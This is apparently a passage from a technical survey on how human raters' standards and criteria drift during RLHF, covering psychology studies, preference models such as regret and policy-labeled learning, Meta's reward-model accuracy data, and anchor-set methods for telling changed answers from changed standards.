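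If k is 0.01, an answer 5 points above the standard raises it by only 0.05, but a hundred answers of that same quality raise it by about 3.2. This slow change fits another result from Chatbot Arena, where voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. In the dog-training experiment, people seemed to judge a learner against its own past behaviour, but Arena voters may judge a model against chatbots in general.

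In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, a related account, a judgment depends on where an item lies between the worst and best examples and on what share of the examples it beats. Suppose an answer has quality 6, and a rater has seen answers spread evenly from 0 to 10. The answer lies 60% of the way up the range and beats 60% of the others. Later, the policy's answers still range from 0 to 10, but 90% of them are better than a 6. The answer is still 60% of the way up the range, but it now beats only 10% of the others. If both parts count equally, its rating falls from 0.60 to 0.35.

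Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed that a change in the mix of examples can alter a yes-or-no judgment. Participants saw up to 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call some dots blue that they would have rejected earlier, while participants who saw a constant mix did not.

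The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to reject ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

Raters who flag harmful answers may similarly begin to flag milder ones as training makes harmful answers rarer. The change in the mix of answers (covariate shift) would then change the label that a rater gives to the same answer (concept drift).

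However, the effect depends on whether people get feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task with 51 people, with and without telling them after each choice whether it was correct. When blue dots became rare, people again called more dots blue without feedback, but fewer with it. One possible reason is that feedback shows people more false alarms when targets are rare, so they become more cautious. Raters who are regularly corrected could therefore have the opposite problem and miss some of the few harmful answers that remain.

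*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the widening without feedback was too small to distinguish from chance. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, also question how general the effect is, since it appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They describe later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This suggests that adding some clearly bad answers to each batch might help keep raters' standards steady.

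Context may also have some effect on judgments that relate one item to another. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that the perceived similarity of colours changed when 90% of them came from one category. But a change in how similar two colours seem is different from a change in which of two answers someone thinks is better.

Standards do not always become stricter. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. A developer therefore cannot assume that old ratings are too generous.

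### When noise looks like drift

Raters can also contradict themselves without any change in standards. A more realistic formula therefore adds a random error e to each rating:

rating = q(x) − b_t + e.

Drift is a change in b_t. It shifts ratings in one direction and remains when a developer averages ratings from many people. Noise comes from e and mostly averages out because it raises some ratings and lowers others.

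In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Participants did not know the human-written idea would be repeated. They scored its overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

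Agreement between the first and second overall scores was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The typical error in a single score was about 1.6 points. Because a change in score includes the error in both scores, one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points for the researchers to be confident that the change was real.

The average score rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +1.01, so chance could explain the rise. With this much noise, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. Some methods of removing outliers made the rise statistically significant, but despite its title, the study provides more evidence of noise than of drift.

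A separate group of 24 people rated all seven of their ideas twice. The scores they gave rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to +0.51. The researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not raise scores by itself. The result also gives little sign of a general change in standards, although the interval includes the 0.44-point rise.

Noise and drift call for different responses. A noisy label is unreliable from the start and gets no worse with age. Averaging several labels would help, but replacing the label with a single new one would not help much. If the standard has drifted, collecting more labels from the old period would only give a more precise estimate of the old standard.

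The study also offers evidence on whether comparisons can reverse. The researchers estimated how much each of the eight criteria contributed to the overall score, and found no significant change in any of these weights between surveys. If priorities were stable, old comparisons between ideas would still hold on average. But a study of this size could miss modest changes, and three weeks is a short time for scientific priorities to shift.

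### A gain that disappeared after correction

Between the two surveys, Zhang and colleagues used some of the ratings from the first survey to adjust an AI evaluator. The adjusted evaluator then picked six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first six, which looks like a benefit of learning from people's ratings.

But the human-written idea had risen by 0.44 points even though its content hadn't changed. Subtracting each participant's change on that idea turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to +0.45. On average, almost three of the six ideas appeared in both surveys, which left less room for improvement. Among ideas that appeared in only one survey, the correction reduced a raw gain of 0.57 points to 0.12, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

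The researchers conclude that tuning to one round of ratings gave only a temporary gain. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the correction relies on one noisy idea per person and the drift it removes was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a real gain of 0.4 points and also with no gain. A developer who used a single repeated answer to correct a reward model's progress would face the same problem.

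### Raters can form their criteria as they work

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed a faster kind of change. They gave nine software practitioners a tool for evaluating the outputs of a language model that extracted names and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants gave outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool used these grades to choose automatic checks for the criteria participants had approved.

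Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they often discovered their criteria by grading. The researchers call this "criteria drift". It took two forms:

- Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output.
- Some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities.

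Several participants realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades. One said they had twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with their previous grades. Another, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Adding a criterion can reverse which of two outputs a person prefers, because it gives weight to a quality that previously had none. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" lowers the threshold for passing, but an output with more proper nouns is still better on that criterion.

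This was a small qualitative study of short sessions, and the model did not improve during them. It shows that people's criteria can change while they label a single batch, so early labels in a new project may be outdated before training starts. It does not estimate how many labels become wrong.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with ten experts in nutrition or mathematics teaching and ten lay users. Participants wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after seeing three answers. The revised criteria focused on features present in the answers. If this also happens in RLHF, a new policy could change what raters look for by producing answers with new strengths or faults. But this study did not measure changes in labels either.

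### Which labels are most exposed?

The best evidence concerns a rising standard, which affects absolute labels. The evidence that raters' priorities change as a policy improves is much thinner.

| Type of label | If the standard rises | If priorities change |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Borderline answers change from up to down | The label can change either way |
| Pass or fail under a written rule | The label can change if the rule leaves room for interpretation | The label holds if the rule covers a single quality |
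| Numerical score | All scores fall, but their order stays the same | The order can change |
| Comparison | The preference stays the same | The preference can reverse if the answers have different strengths |

Thumbs-up/down ratings are probably the most vulnerable to changing standards, because raters decide for themselves how good an answer must be to earn a thumbs-up. If that standard rises by 1 in log-odds, an answer that used to have a 50% chance of a thumbs-up now has a 27% chance, while a much better answer drops only from 98% to 95%. The change mostly affects borderline answers, but an old thumbs-up doesn't show whether the answer was borderline.

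A written pass-or-fail rule can help if people can check it objectively, like a rule that a summary must be under 100 words. Rules about harm or quality leave more room for people's standards to shift. Participants in Levari and colleagues' research changed their judgments even though the question stayed the same, and some participants in Shankar and colleagues' research reinterpreted their own rules.

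Numerical scores can shift too, but they keep more information than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If every score has fallen by half a point, a developer who can measure the shift can add half a point back. This works less well near the ends of the scale, because a rater who already gives the lowest score cannot go any lower.

Comparisons are the safest choice when raters' standards rise but their priorities stay the same. A developer with votes like Chatbot Arena's could keep using the old choices between answers but be more cautious about old "both are bad" votes, or their absence. Comparisons lose this advantage when new guidelines change raters' priorities, as in the InstructGPT project.

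## Can a comparison depend on the policies that produced the two behaviours?

The argument that old comparisons stay valid when standards rise uniformly assumes that raters judge only the behaviour they are shown. In training for robots or game-playing agents, raters usually compare short segments of a longer task, and they may also consider what would happen next. If what happens next depends on the policy, the segment that is better under a clumsy policy could be worse under a skilled one.

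### Two ways to score a segment

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues popularised, is the partial-return model. It adds up the rewards within each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred) = sigmoid(rewards in segment 1 − rewards in segment 2).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look instead at how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. In this regret model,

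regret = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)], and

P(segment 1 preferred) = sigmoid(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

V*(s) is the most reward the learner could expect from state s onwards, and Q*(s,a) is the most it could expect after taking action a there. Each term is the action's advantage under an optimal policy, with the sign reversed. A good decision has no regret even if bad luck spoils the result. When actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

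regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the segment + V*(end)).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and earns 50 for reaching its destination. From five moves away, the best possible total is 45. One segment takes the van two squares closer. The other takes it two squares further away but collects a coin worth 1 point, which then disappears.

| | Direct segment | Coin segment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the segment | −2 | −1 |
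| Moves left to the destination | 3 | 7 |
| Best total from there | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 | 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3 |

The partial-return model gives the coin segment a 73% chance of winning the comparison, while the regret model gives it 5%.

Neither formula includes the policy that produced the segment. Regret measures how far a segment is from optimal behaviour, and optimal behaviour stays the same as the learner improves. If people follow either model exactly, their old comparisons remain valid.

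### What people chose

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a delivery game by playing it. On a 10-by-10 grid, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

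They scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. Giving each option 50% every time scores 0.69. The partial-return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses mean the models typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual choices well.

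People also cared about where a segment left the van. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, they tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more. When the researchers trained on small sets of these preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With large sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help partial return, so the comparison was not biased against it.

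This is an early result from one simple game whose rewards the participants had been taught. It suggests that people consider more than the rewards in a segment, but it doesn't show whose future driving they have in mind. The study did not test whether knowing the driver's skill would change their choices.

### The question affects the choice

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, an overlapping team (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) later studied whether people could learn to follow a particular preference model. They used similar delivery games and compared each intervention with a control group.

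| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's score | 39 to 43 | Clear (p < 0.01) | Clear (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Clear (p < 0.01) | Clear (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Clear (p < 0.01) | None detected |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | None detected |

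In the last experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. The regret training did not carry over to a new game, and the researchers suspect this was because calculating regret tired people out. The control group in that game already followed the regret model fairly closely, which supports the earlier finding.

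The groups were small, but the results matter for stored comparisons. If a developer changes the question or the rater training between rounds, people may choose differently between the same two segments even though they want the same outcome, which would be concept drift.

### Whose future does the judge imagine?

The regret model assumes that people know the best way to continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often don't. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right. This person therefore prefers a segment in which the robot moves left. An algorithm that assumes correct beliefs would infer that the person values being on the left.

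One proposal, the bootstrapped return, adds the rewards in the segment to V(end), the future reward the person expects after the segment ends. Under certain assumptions, a reward function learned this way provably reflects the person's goals even if their expectations are wrong.

Expectations may also depend on which policy is acting. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume that people expect the policy they are watching to keep acting the same way. Under this assumption, an old comparison can reverse as the policy improves.

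Suppose two segments have equal rewards. The first leaves the van two moves from its destination but next to a sheep, while the second leaves it eight moves away on an empty road. A skilled policy would earn 48 from the first position and 42 from the second. A clumsy policy would hit the sheep half the time from the first position, for an average of about (48 − 50) / 2 = −1, but would still earn 42 from the second. Someone comparing the segments would therefore prefer the first if they expect skilled driving and the second if they expect clumsy driving. The expected policy affects the comparison because clumsiness lowers the reward from only the first position.

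It is unclear whether people judge this way. The dog-training studies suggest that people can track a learner's ability, which they would need to do to predict its behaviour. But Assmus and colleagues used simulated preferences, and their robot experiments used the rewards from the rest of each run in place of a person's forecast.

If people judge this way, a developer could try fitting one reward function to all rounds but a separate V to each. This goes beyond Marklund and Van Roy's theorem, which covers a single, fixed set of expectations.

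### Labelling behaviour with its policy

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) address the problem by recording which policy produced each segment. They compare their method, PPL, with contrastive preference learning (CPL), which also trains a policy directly on comparisons. CPL scores every recorded action as if an optimal policy would take over afterwards.

This can misassign credit. If the clumsy policy produced both segments in the sheep example, a judge who expects the clumsy driving to continue would choose the empty road. CPL would treat this as evidence against driving past the sheep towards the destination, even for a skilled driver. If the stored data also include the opposite preference for a skilled policy's segments, the contradiction looks like randomness in the environment. Cho and colleagues call this "likelihood mismatch".

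Their version of regret therefore replaces the best possible future with the one the original policy would produce:

regret = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a),

where π is the policy that produced the segment. PPL uses this as follows:

1. The developer stores each segment with a policy label, which records the probabilities that π gave to actions along the way.
2. A judge chooses between two segments.
3. The algorithm gives each segment a score, the sum over steps of [log π_new(a|s) − D]. Here π_new is the policy in training, and D is the average difference between π and π_new over the next few steps, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.
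4. Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(α × (score of the chosen segment − score of the rejected one)), where α is a positive constant.

The first part of the score makes the chosen actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The second part, D, moves the new policy towards the policy that produced the chosen segment and away from the one that produced the rejected segment. D comes from a theorem that the gap between Q^π and its optimal value is proportional to the expected divergence between π and the optimal policy over later steps. The optimal policy is unknown during training, so π_new takes its place. Without D, the loss reduces to CPL's.

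In the sheep example, a skilled π_new would act very differently from the clumsy policy after the first segment ends, so D would be large if it covered those steps. A large D would account for much of the rejection, so there would be less reason to make the approach itself unlikely. The judge's choice in the data doesn't change, but the algorithm interprets it differently.

### Do policy labels help?

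Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The preferences between segments were synthetic and came from an automatic evaluator trained with a policy that always succeeded. The experiments therefore test whether policy labels help an algorithm learn, not whether human comparisons depend on the policy.

One kind of dataset contained behaviour from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and the other also included behaviour from policies with a success rate of about 20%. The table averages the reported success rates over the six tasks. The P-IQL method first fits a separate reward model.

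| Stored behaviour | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, all pairs compared | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| One skill level, each segment compared once | 51% | 69% | 72% |
| Two skill levels, all pairs compared | 34% | 52% | 57% |
| Two skill levels, each segment compared once | 40% | 58% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and beat P-IQL in 14. Its average lead over CPL was larger on mixed data, as the theory predicts. But on the datasets from the original CPL study, the two methods were almost level, at about 65% against 64% on one and 63% against 62% on the other. The large gains therefore depend on how the dataset was built.

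A more direct test replaced only the true policy labels, using instead a guess that each old policy always took the recorded action. Performance fell slightly on data from a single skill level but substantially on mixed data. This is the best evidence that the labels help, and it suggests that a developer who keeps feedback from many rounds should also keep the action probabilities.

PPL also has an online version, which collects new comparisons throughout training. Each comparison pairs a segment from the newest policy with one from a policy picked at random from the last 25. The algorithm generates three times as many segments from the newest policy as it needs and selects among them by regret, but it picks the older policy's segments at random. It then trains on all the comparisons collected so far, so old comparisons stay in the data even after their policies fall outside the last 25.

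On five tasks, online PPL performed about as well as PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns a reward model. PPL used 8.8% as many parameters as PEBBLE and, unlike PEBBLE, had no pretraining. The researchers did not test online PPL without policy labels, so this result doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

### When a language model's answer is complete

If a rater compares two complete answers to one prompt, the rater has no future behaviour to imagine. Both answers start from the same prompt, so V*(start) cancels out, and both end the task, so V*(end) is zero. Knox and colleagues point out that in this special case the regret model makes the same prediction as the partial-return model. PPL's D also disappears if the algorithm treats the whole answer as one action, because no later steps remain. Ordinary comparisons of complete chatbot answers therefore avoid this problem, although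 they can still reverse if raters' priorities change.

A comparison can again depend on the policies when people judge unfinished work. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people assess a partial line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. They adapt policy-dependent regret to reasoning steps and report gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data. But these gains do not prove that people judge this way.

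Some automatic labels depend on the policy by design. Kim and colleagues describe a common method that rates a reasoning step by how often a model reaches the correct answer from there. Suppose an early model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts after an elegant first step and in 6 of 10 after a laborious one. If a later model succeeds in 9 of 10 after the elegant step and 8 of 10 after the laborious one, the elegant step now has the higher rating, even though the problem and the marking are the same.

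Conversations raise the same issue if raters judge one turn at a time. A clarifying question is useful only if the model makes good use of the reply, so a rater might reject it from an early model and prefer it from a later one. Similarly, an ambitious plan to reorganise a program may be a good choice only if the coding agent can finish the work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their interventions to be particularly useful for these longer tasks, where the models of preference can make different predictions.

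Developers can avoid the guesswork by having raters compare finished conversations or tasks from the same starting point, but these take longer to review. Assmus and colleagues analyse a compromise based on segment length. Longer segments reduce the influence of the judge's forecast, but raters can compare fewer of them in the same time. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, an error in the forecast keeps 96% of its weight after a 5-step segment and 61% after a 50-step segment. In one simulated robot task, the best segment length increased with the total amount of behaviour the judge could review.

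## How can a developer tell changed answers from changed standards?

When a reward model starts to mispredict people's choices, its errors alone don't show whether the answers have changed or the people judging them have.

### A failure with a fixed standard

A 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how badly a reward model can fail when only the behaviour changes. In many of their tests, a program replaced the human judge. It preferred the clip with the higher true score, so its standard could not drift. The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in this experiment they collected all of them at the beginning, 700 for each simulated robot and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

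The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned how to avoid losing points but not how to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The researchers' explanation is that a policy reaches different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on the early ones captures just part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses almost every point. Its clips contain many missed balls and hardly any winning shots, so a reward model could learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. Every label was correct, and the program would have labeled the same clips the same way at the end of training.

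Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. In their usual schedule, the rate of new comparisons halved each time the number of training steps doubled. This gave the reward model a good start and still let it adapt.

Reward models now start from large language models, so the size of the 2017 failure is a poor guide to what would happen today. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models are still unreliable when questions come from a new field or become harder, or when the reasoning has a different format.

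### How to read an accuracy matrix

A developer can check whether old and new labels conflict without collecting more labels. After each batch, the developer trains a reward model on all the data so far, then measures how accurately each model predicts the labels in every batch. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* reports these accuracies for four batches from late 2024. In these batches, annotators read stored conversations and chose between alternative replies, so guessing would score 50%.

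| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each row shows one reward model's accuracy across the batches. Accuracy drops to between 55% and 62% on batches that came after the model's training data. New kinds of replies or new priorities among the annotators could cause this drop. The December reward model predicted the later batches as well as it predicted the September batch, so added noise alone doesn't explain the drop.

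The two explanations lead to different predictions for each column, which follows one batch as the training data grow. Suppose standards changed, so that annotators chose a playful reply over a plain one 75% of the time in September but chose the plain one 75% of the time in December. A reward model that always favours playful replies would match 75% of the September labels and 25% of the December ones, and one that always favours plain replies would do the reverse. Training on December's labels should therefore lower accuracy on September's.

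At Meta, adding a new batch of labels never lowered reward-model accuracy on an older batch by more than one percentage point. Accuracy on the September batch, for example, went from 72.5% to 71.5%, 73.2% and finally 74.2%. One reward model could fit all four sets of labels, which points to changed answers (covariate shift) more than to changed standards (concept drift).

Meta also had annotators hold their own chats with the characters and judge the replies turn by turn. The pattern was similar but weaker. The September reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch of these chats and 50% to 51% on the later batches, about the same as guessing. The December reward model scored between 63% and 67% on all four batches.

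Adding the October batch left accuracy on the November and December batches level or slightly lower. It should have raised accuracy if replies were changing gradually in one direction. The Meta team suggests that each batch contained fairly distinct preference patterns. This could happen if each batch covered different kinds of conversation, or if annotators' priorities changed along with the replies.

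### Why a lack of conflict is not proof

Concept drift can be present even when the matrix shows no conflict, because a reward model can learn a separate standard for each batch if the answers look different. For example, if the September replies were long and the December ones short, the model could learn to prefer playful replies among long ones and plain replies among short ones, and be right 75% of the time in both months.

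Meta's reward models could distinguish the batches by changes in the replies or the earlier conversation, since their input included both. The average reply shrank from 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the version released in August to 45 in the one released at the end of September. The chatbots also began to generate images in September.

The matrix also contains only comparisons, so it could not reveal annotators who had become uniformly stricter.

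The report also does not state whether Meta excluded the comparisons it used to score a reward model from that model's training data. If some were included, the high accuracy on familiar batches would partly reflect memorisation, and the lack of conflict would be weaker evidence.

The Meta team's explanation, that its annotation guidelines stayed consistent, is plausible, but the team had no comparison group with changing guidelines. Annotators may even have labelled some of the December batch under changed guidelines, because the team adjusted them after version 12 and the batch is dated 29 December, a week before the release of version 13. Adding that batch barely affected the reward model's accuracy on the earlier ones. Perhaps the adjustment was small, the reward model could tell the December replies from earlier ones, or the annotators finished before the change.

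### Testing old and new prompts on users

Meta also directly measured how much training on old data hurts a model. It trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. It then compared them in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one model or the other over the same period.

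The model trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much people use the chatbots if they use them at all) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly people use them). Each prompt was an unfinished conversation, so the older prompts included replies from older versions of the chatbot.

The test reused old prompts but not old labels. Both copies wrote new replies during training, and a reward model scored them. The result is evidence that covariate shift is harmful even without a change in standards, but it may also reflect the topics people were discussing, since newer prompts come from more recent users. Meta gives no margin of error for either figure.

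Another advantage of an A/B test is that a general rise in users' expectations affects both groups. A reward model ranked version 12's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Rising expectations cannot explain the fall, because users in the other group would have become more demanding too. Meta attributes it to the policy producing replies that the reward model scored unreliably. The same kind of comparison on prompts from internal testers had given version 12 only 43.7%, which was a warning sign. The team now treats a figure above 65% as a reason for caution.

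### Having people judge old answers again

A developer can check whether people would still give an old answer the same label by having people judge the same set of old answers, called an anchor set, in each round. None of the tests above shows this directly. Chatbot Arena's voters similarly kept judging models that hadn't changed.

The US national school assessment, NAEP, offers a precedent. Its current scorers also mark a pool of students' answers from an earlier assessment, and the organisers check how often the new scores agree with the old ones. NCES, the government agency that publishes the results, compares this agreement rate with the rate between two scorers in the earlier year. The two rates should be within 8% of each other for questions worth two or three points, and within 10% for those worth four to six. NCES needs the earlier rate as a baseline because normal agreement varies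 widely, from close to 100% expected on a simple mathematics question to an acceptable 60% on a complex writing task.

The same idea works for RLHF:

1. Choose pairs of answers at random from earlier rounds, and keep them out of the reward model's training data.
2. Have raters judge some pairs twice within a few days, to measure how often they contradict themselves when their standards have had little time to change.
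3. In each new round, mix the old pairs into the ordinary work without marking them as old.
4. Give the same pairs to raters from the earlier rounds and to new ones.
5. Ask which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend recording both.
6. Compare the changes since the original labels with the ordinary disagreement from step 2.

Selecting stored answers at random for re-rating matters because each label depends partly on chance. Suppose raters would approve half of the stored answers 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A developer who picks only answers with a thumbs-up will get, on average, four from the better half for every one from the worse half. If people judge these answers again by the same standard, they will approve about (4 × 80% + 1 × 20%) / 5 = 68% of them. Approval seems to have dropped from 100% to 68%,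 even though the standard hasn't changed.

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) reports a related problem in school tests. When organisers select old exam papers by their original scores, both the agreement rate and the usual test for a change in the average score can mislead. Reweighting the results corrects the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

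Developers could hide repeated pairs in new work, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did. Its raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two answers in the opposite order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Raters also saw pairs of identical answers, which can reveal someone who is not reading carefully.

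Old pairs should make up only a small part of each session. Levari and colleagues showed that people's standards depend on the mix of examples they see, so a session full of old answers might bring back the old standard. Hiding the old pairs may not work perfectly, since raters may recognise an old model's style.

New raters can make a system seem to have changed, or hide a real change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers' scores for 2,611 job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and took on about half of the work, and the average score stopped showing a clear improvement. After adjusting for the reviewers, the researchers estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. With half of the work,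 the stricter reviewer could lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to hide most of that improvement.

Their method treats each score as a sum:

score = quality of the agent at the time + effect of the reviewer + noise.

If two reviewers score the same batch, the agent's quality is the same for both, so the average gap between their scores shows how much stricter one of them is. This assumes that neither reviewer gets harder interviews and that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. A developer who suspects drift cannot assume constant strictness. If all the reviewers became stricter together, a developer using this method would mistake their lower scores for a worse agent.

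An anchor set avoids this problem because its old answers do not change. If the original raters now judge them differently, their standards have changed. If the original raters judge them as before but new raters judge them differently, the difference comes from the change in raters, and better training for the new raters may help.

**Measuring ordinary disagreement.** In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent in this way, so removing a few careless raters would not solve the problem.

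The two judgments should be made close together in time, since people also learn from the work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement may be noise and some may be improvement, but a developer can't distinguish them using two sets of labels made so long apart.

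### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 400 anchor pairs from round 1. Raters who judged them twice within three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. When the same raters judge the pairs again in round 5, their choices match those from round 1 only 60% of the time. How many of their preferences have changed?

The choices differ in 40% of pairs, 8 percentage points more than the 32% that ordinary noise would account for. The share of preferences that changed is larger than 8%, because noise also hides some changes. A rater whose preference has reversed may still make the same choice twice if one of the choices was a slip.

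A simple model corrects for this. Assume that raters favour one answer in each pair and choose it with probability p each time.

1. Two choices match if both are for the favoured answer or both are for the other one. The chance of this is p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which fits the noise that the developer measured.
2. If the raters' preference has reversed, the choices match only if exactly one of them was a slip. The chance of this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
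3. If preferences have reversed in a share d of the pairs, the overall rate of matching choices is 0.68 × (1 − d) + 0.32 × d = 0.68 − 0.36d.
4. The developer observed a rate of 0.60, so d = 0.08 / 0.36, or about 22%.

Raters now prefer the other answer in about 22% of the pairs. When the labels were new, 20% of them contradicted the raters' usual preference because of mistakes. About 33% of those same labels contradict what raters usually prefer now.

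If the judgments are independent, 400 pairs in each measurement give a 95% interval of about ±6.6 points around the 8-point difference, so the share of reversed preferences could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. With 75 pairs in each, the interval would be about ±15 points, too wide to detect this drift. Narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 2,000 pairs in each. The estimate also relies on all pairs being equally hard to judge, but close pairs are more likely to change for either reason.

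The direction of the changes can be a more sensitive test. In this example, raters changed their choice on 160 of the 400 pairs. If the changes were all noise, about half should go towards the shorter answer. Suppose 107 did, and 53 went towards the longer one. That gap of 54 is well above the 25 or so that chance would rarely exceed, so raters have probably come to prefer shorter answers. The developer doesn't have to measure noise separately for this test, but does have to choose the right feature to examine. Someone who tries dozens of features will find a few large gaps by chance.

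Absolute ratings are simpler to analyse because noise mostly averages out over a random set of anchors. If raters approved 60% of the anchors in round 1 and approve 50% now, the estimated drift is 10 percentage points.

Today's raters can judge the old answers in an anchor set, but nobody can find out how the raters of round 1 would have judged today's answers. If the policy has started to write computer programs, for example, anchors from before then cannot show whether standards for programs have changed. The developer can add some new pairs to the set in each round and keep the old ones, so that every kind of answer eventually has earlier ratings to compare with new ones.

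### Symptoms and checks

Automatic alarms can flag possible drift, but the developer still has to find the cause. The table lists common symptoms, with checks that can narrow it down.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts new labels badly, but after retraining it predicts old and new labels well | New kinds of answers, or new priorities that the reward model has linked to the style of the answers | Have people judge old pairs again. Their preferences should hold if only the answers changed |
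| Retraining on new labels lowers accuracy on old ones | Changed priorities, or a reward model that forgets or is too small | Retrain a larger reward model on all the data together, and have people judge old pairs again |
| The reward model is inaccurate even on the kind of answers it has just trained on | Noisy labels, or answers of similar quality | Have people judge the same pairs twice within days, and measure accuracy on pairs where several raters agree |
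| People approve fewer of the new answers | Worse answers, harder prompts or stricter raters | Compare approval of the old answers in the anchor set over the same period |
| People approve fewer anchors but still prefer the same answer in each pair | Stricter raters | Compare the original raters with new ones, to see whether individuals or the team changed |
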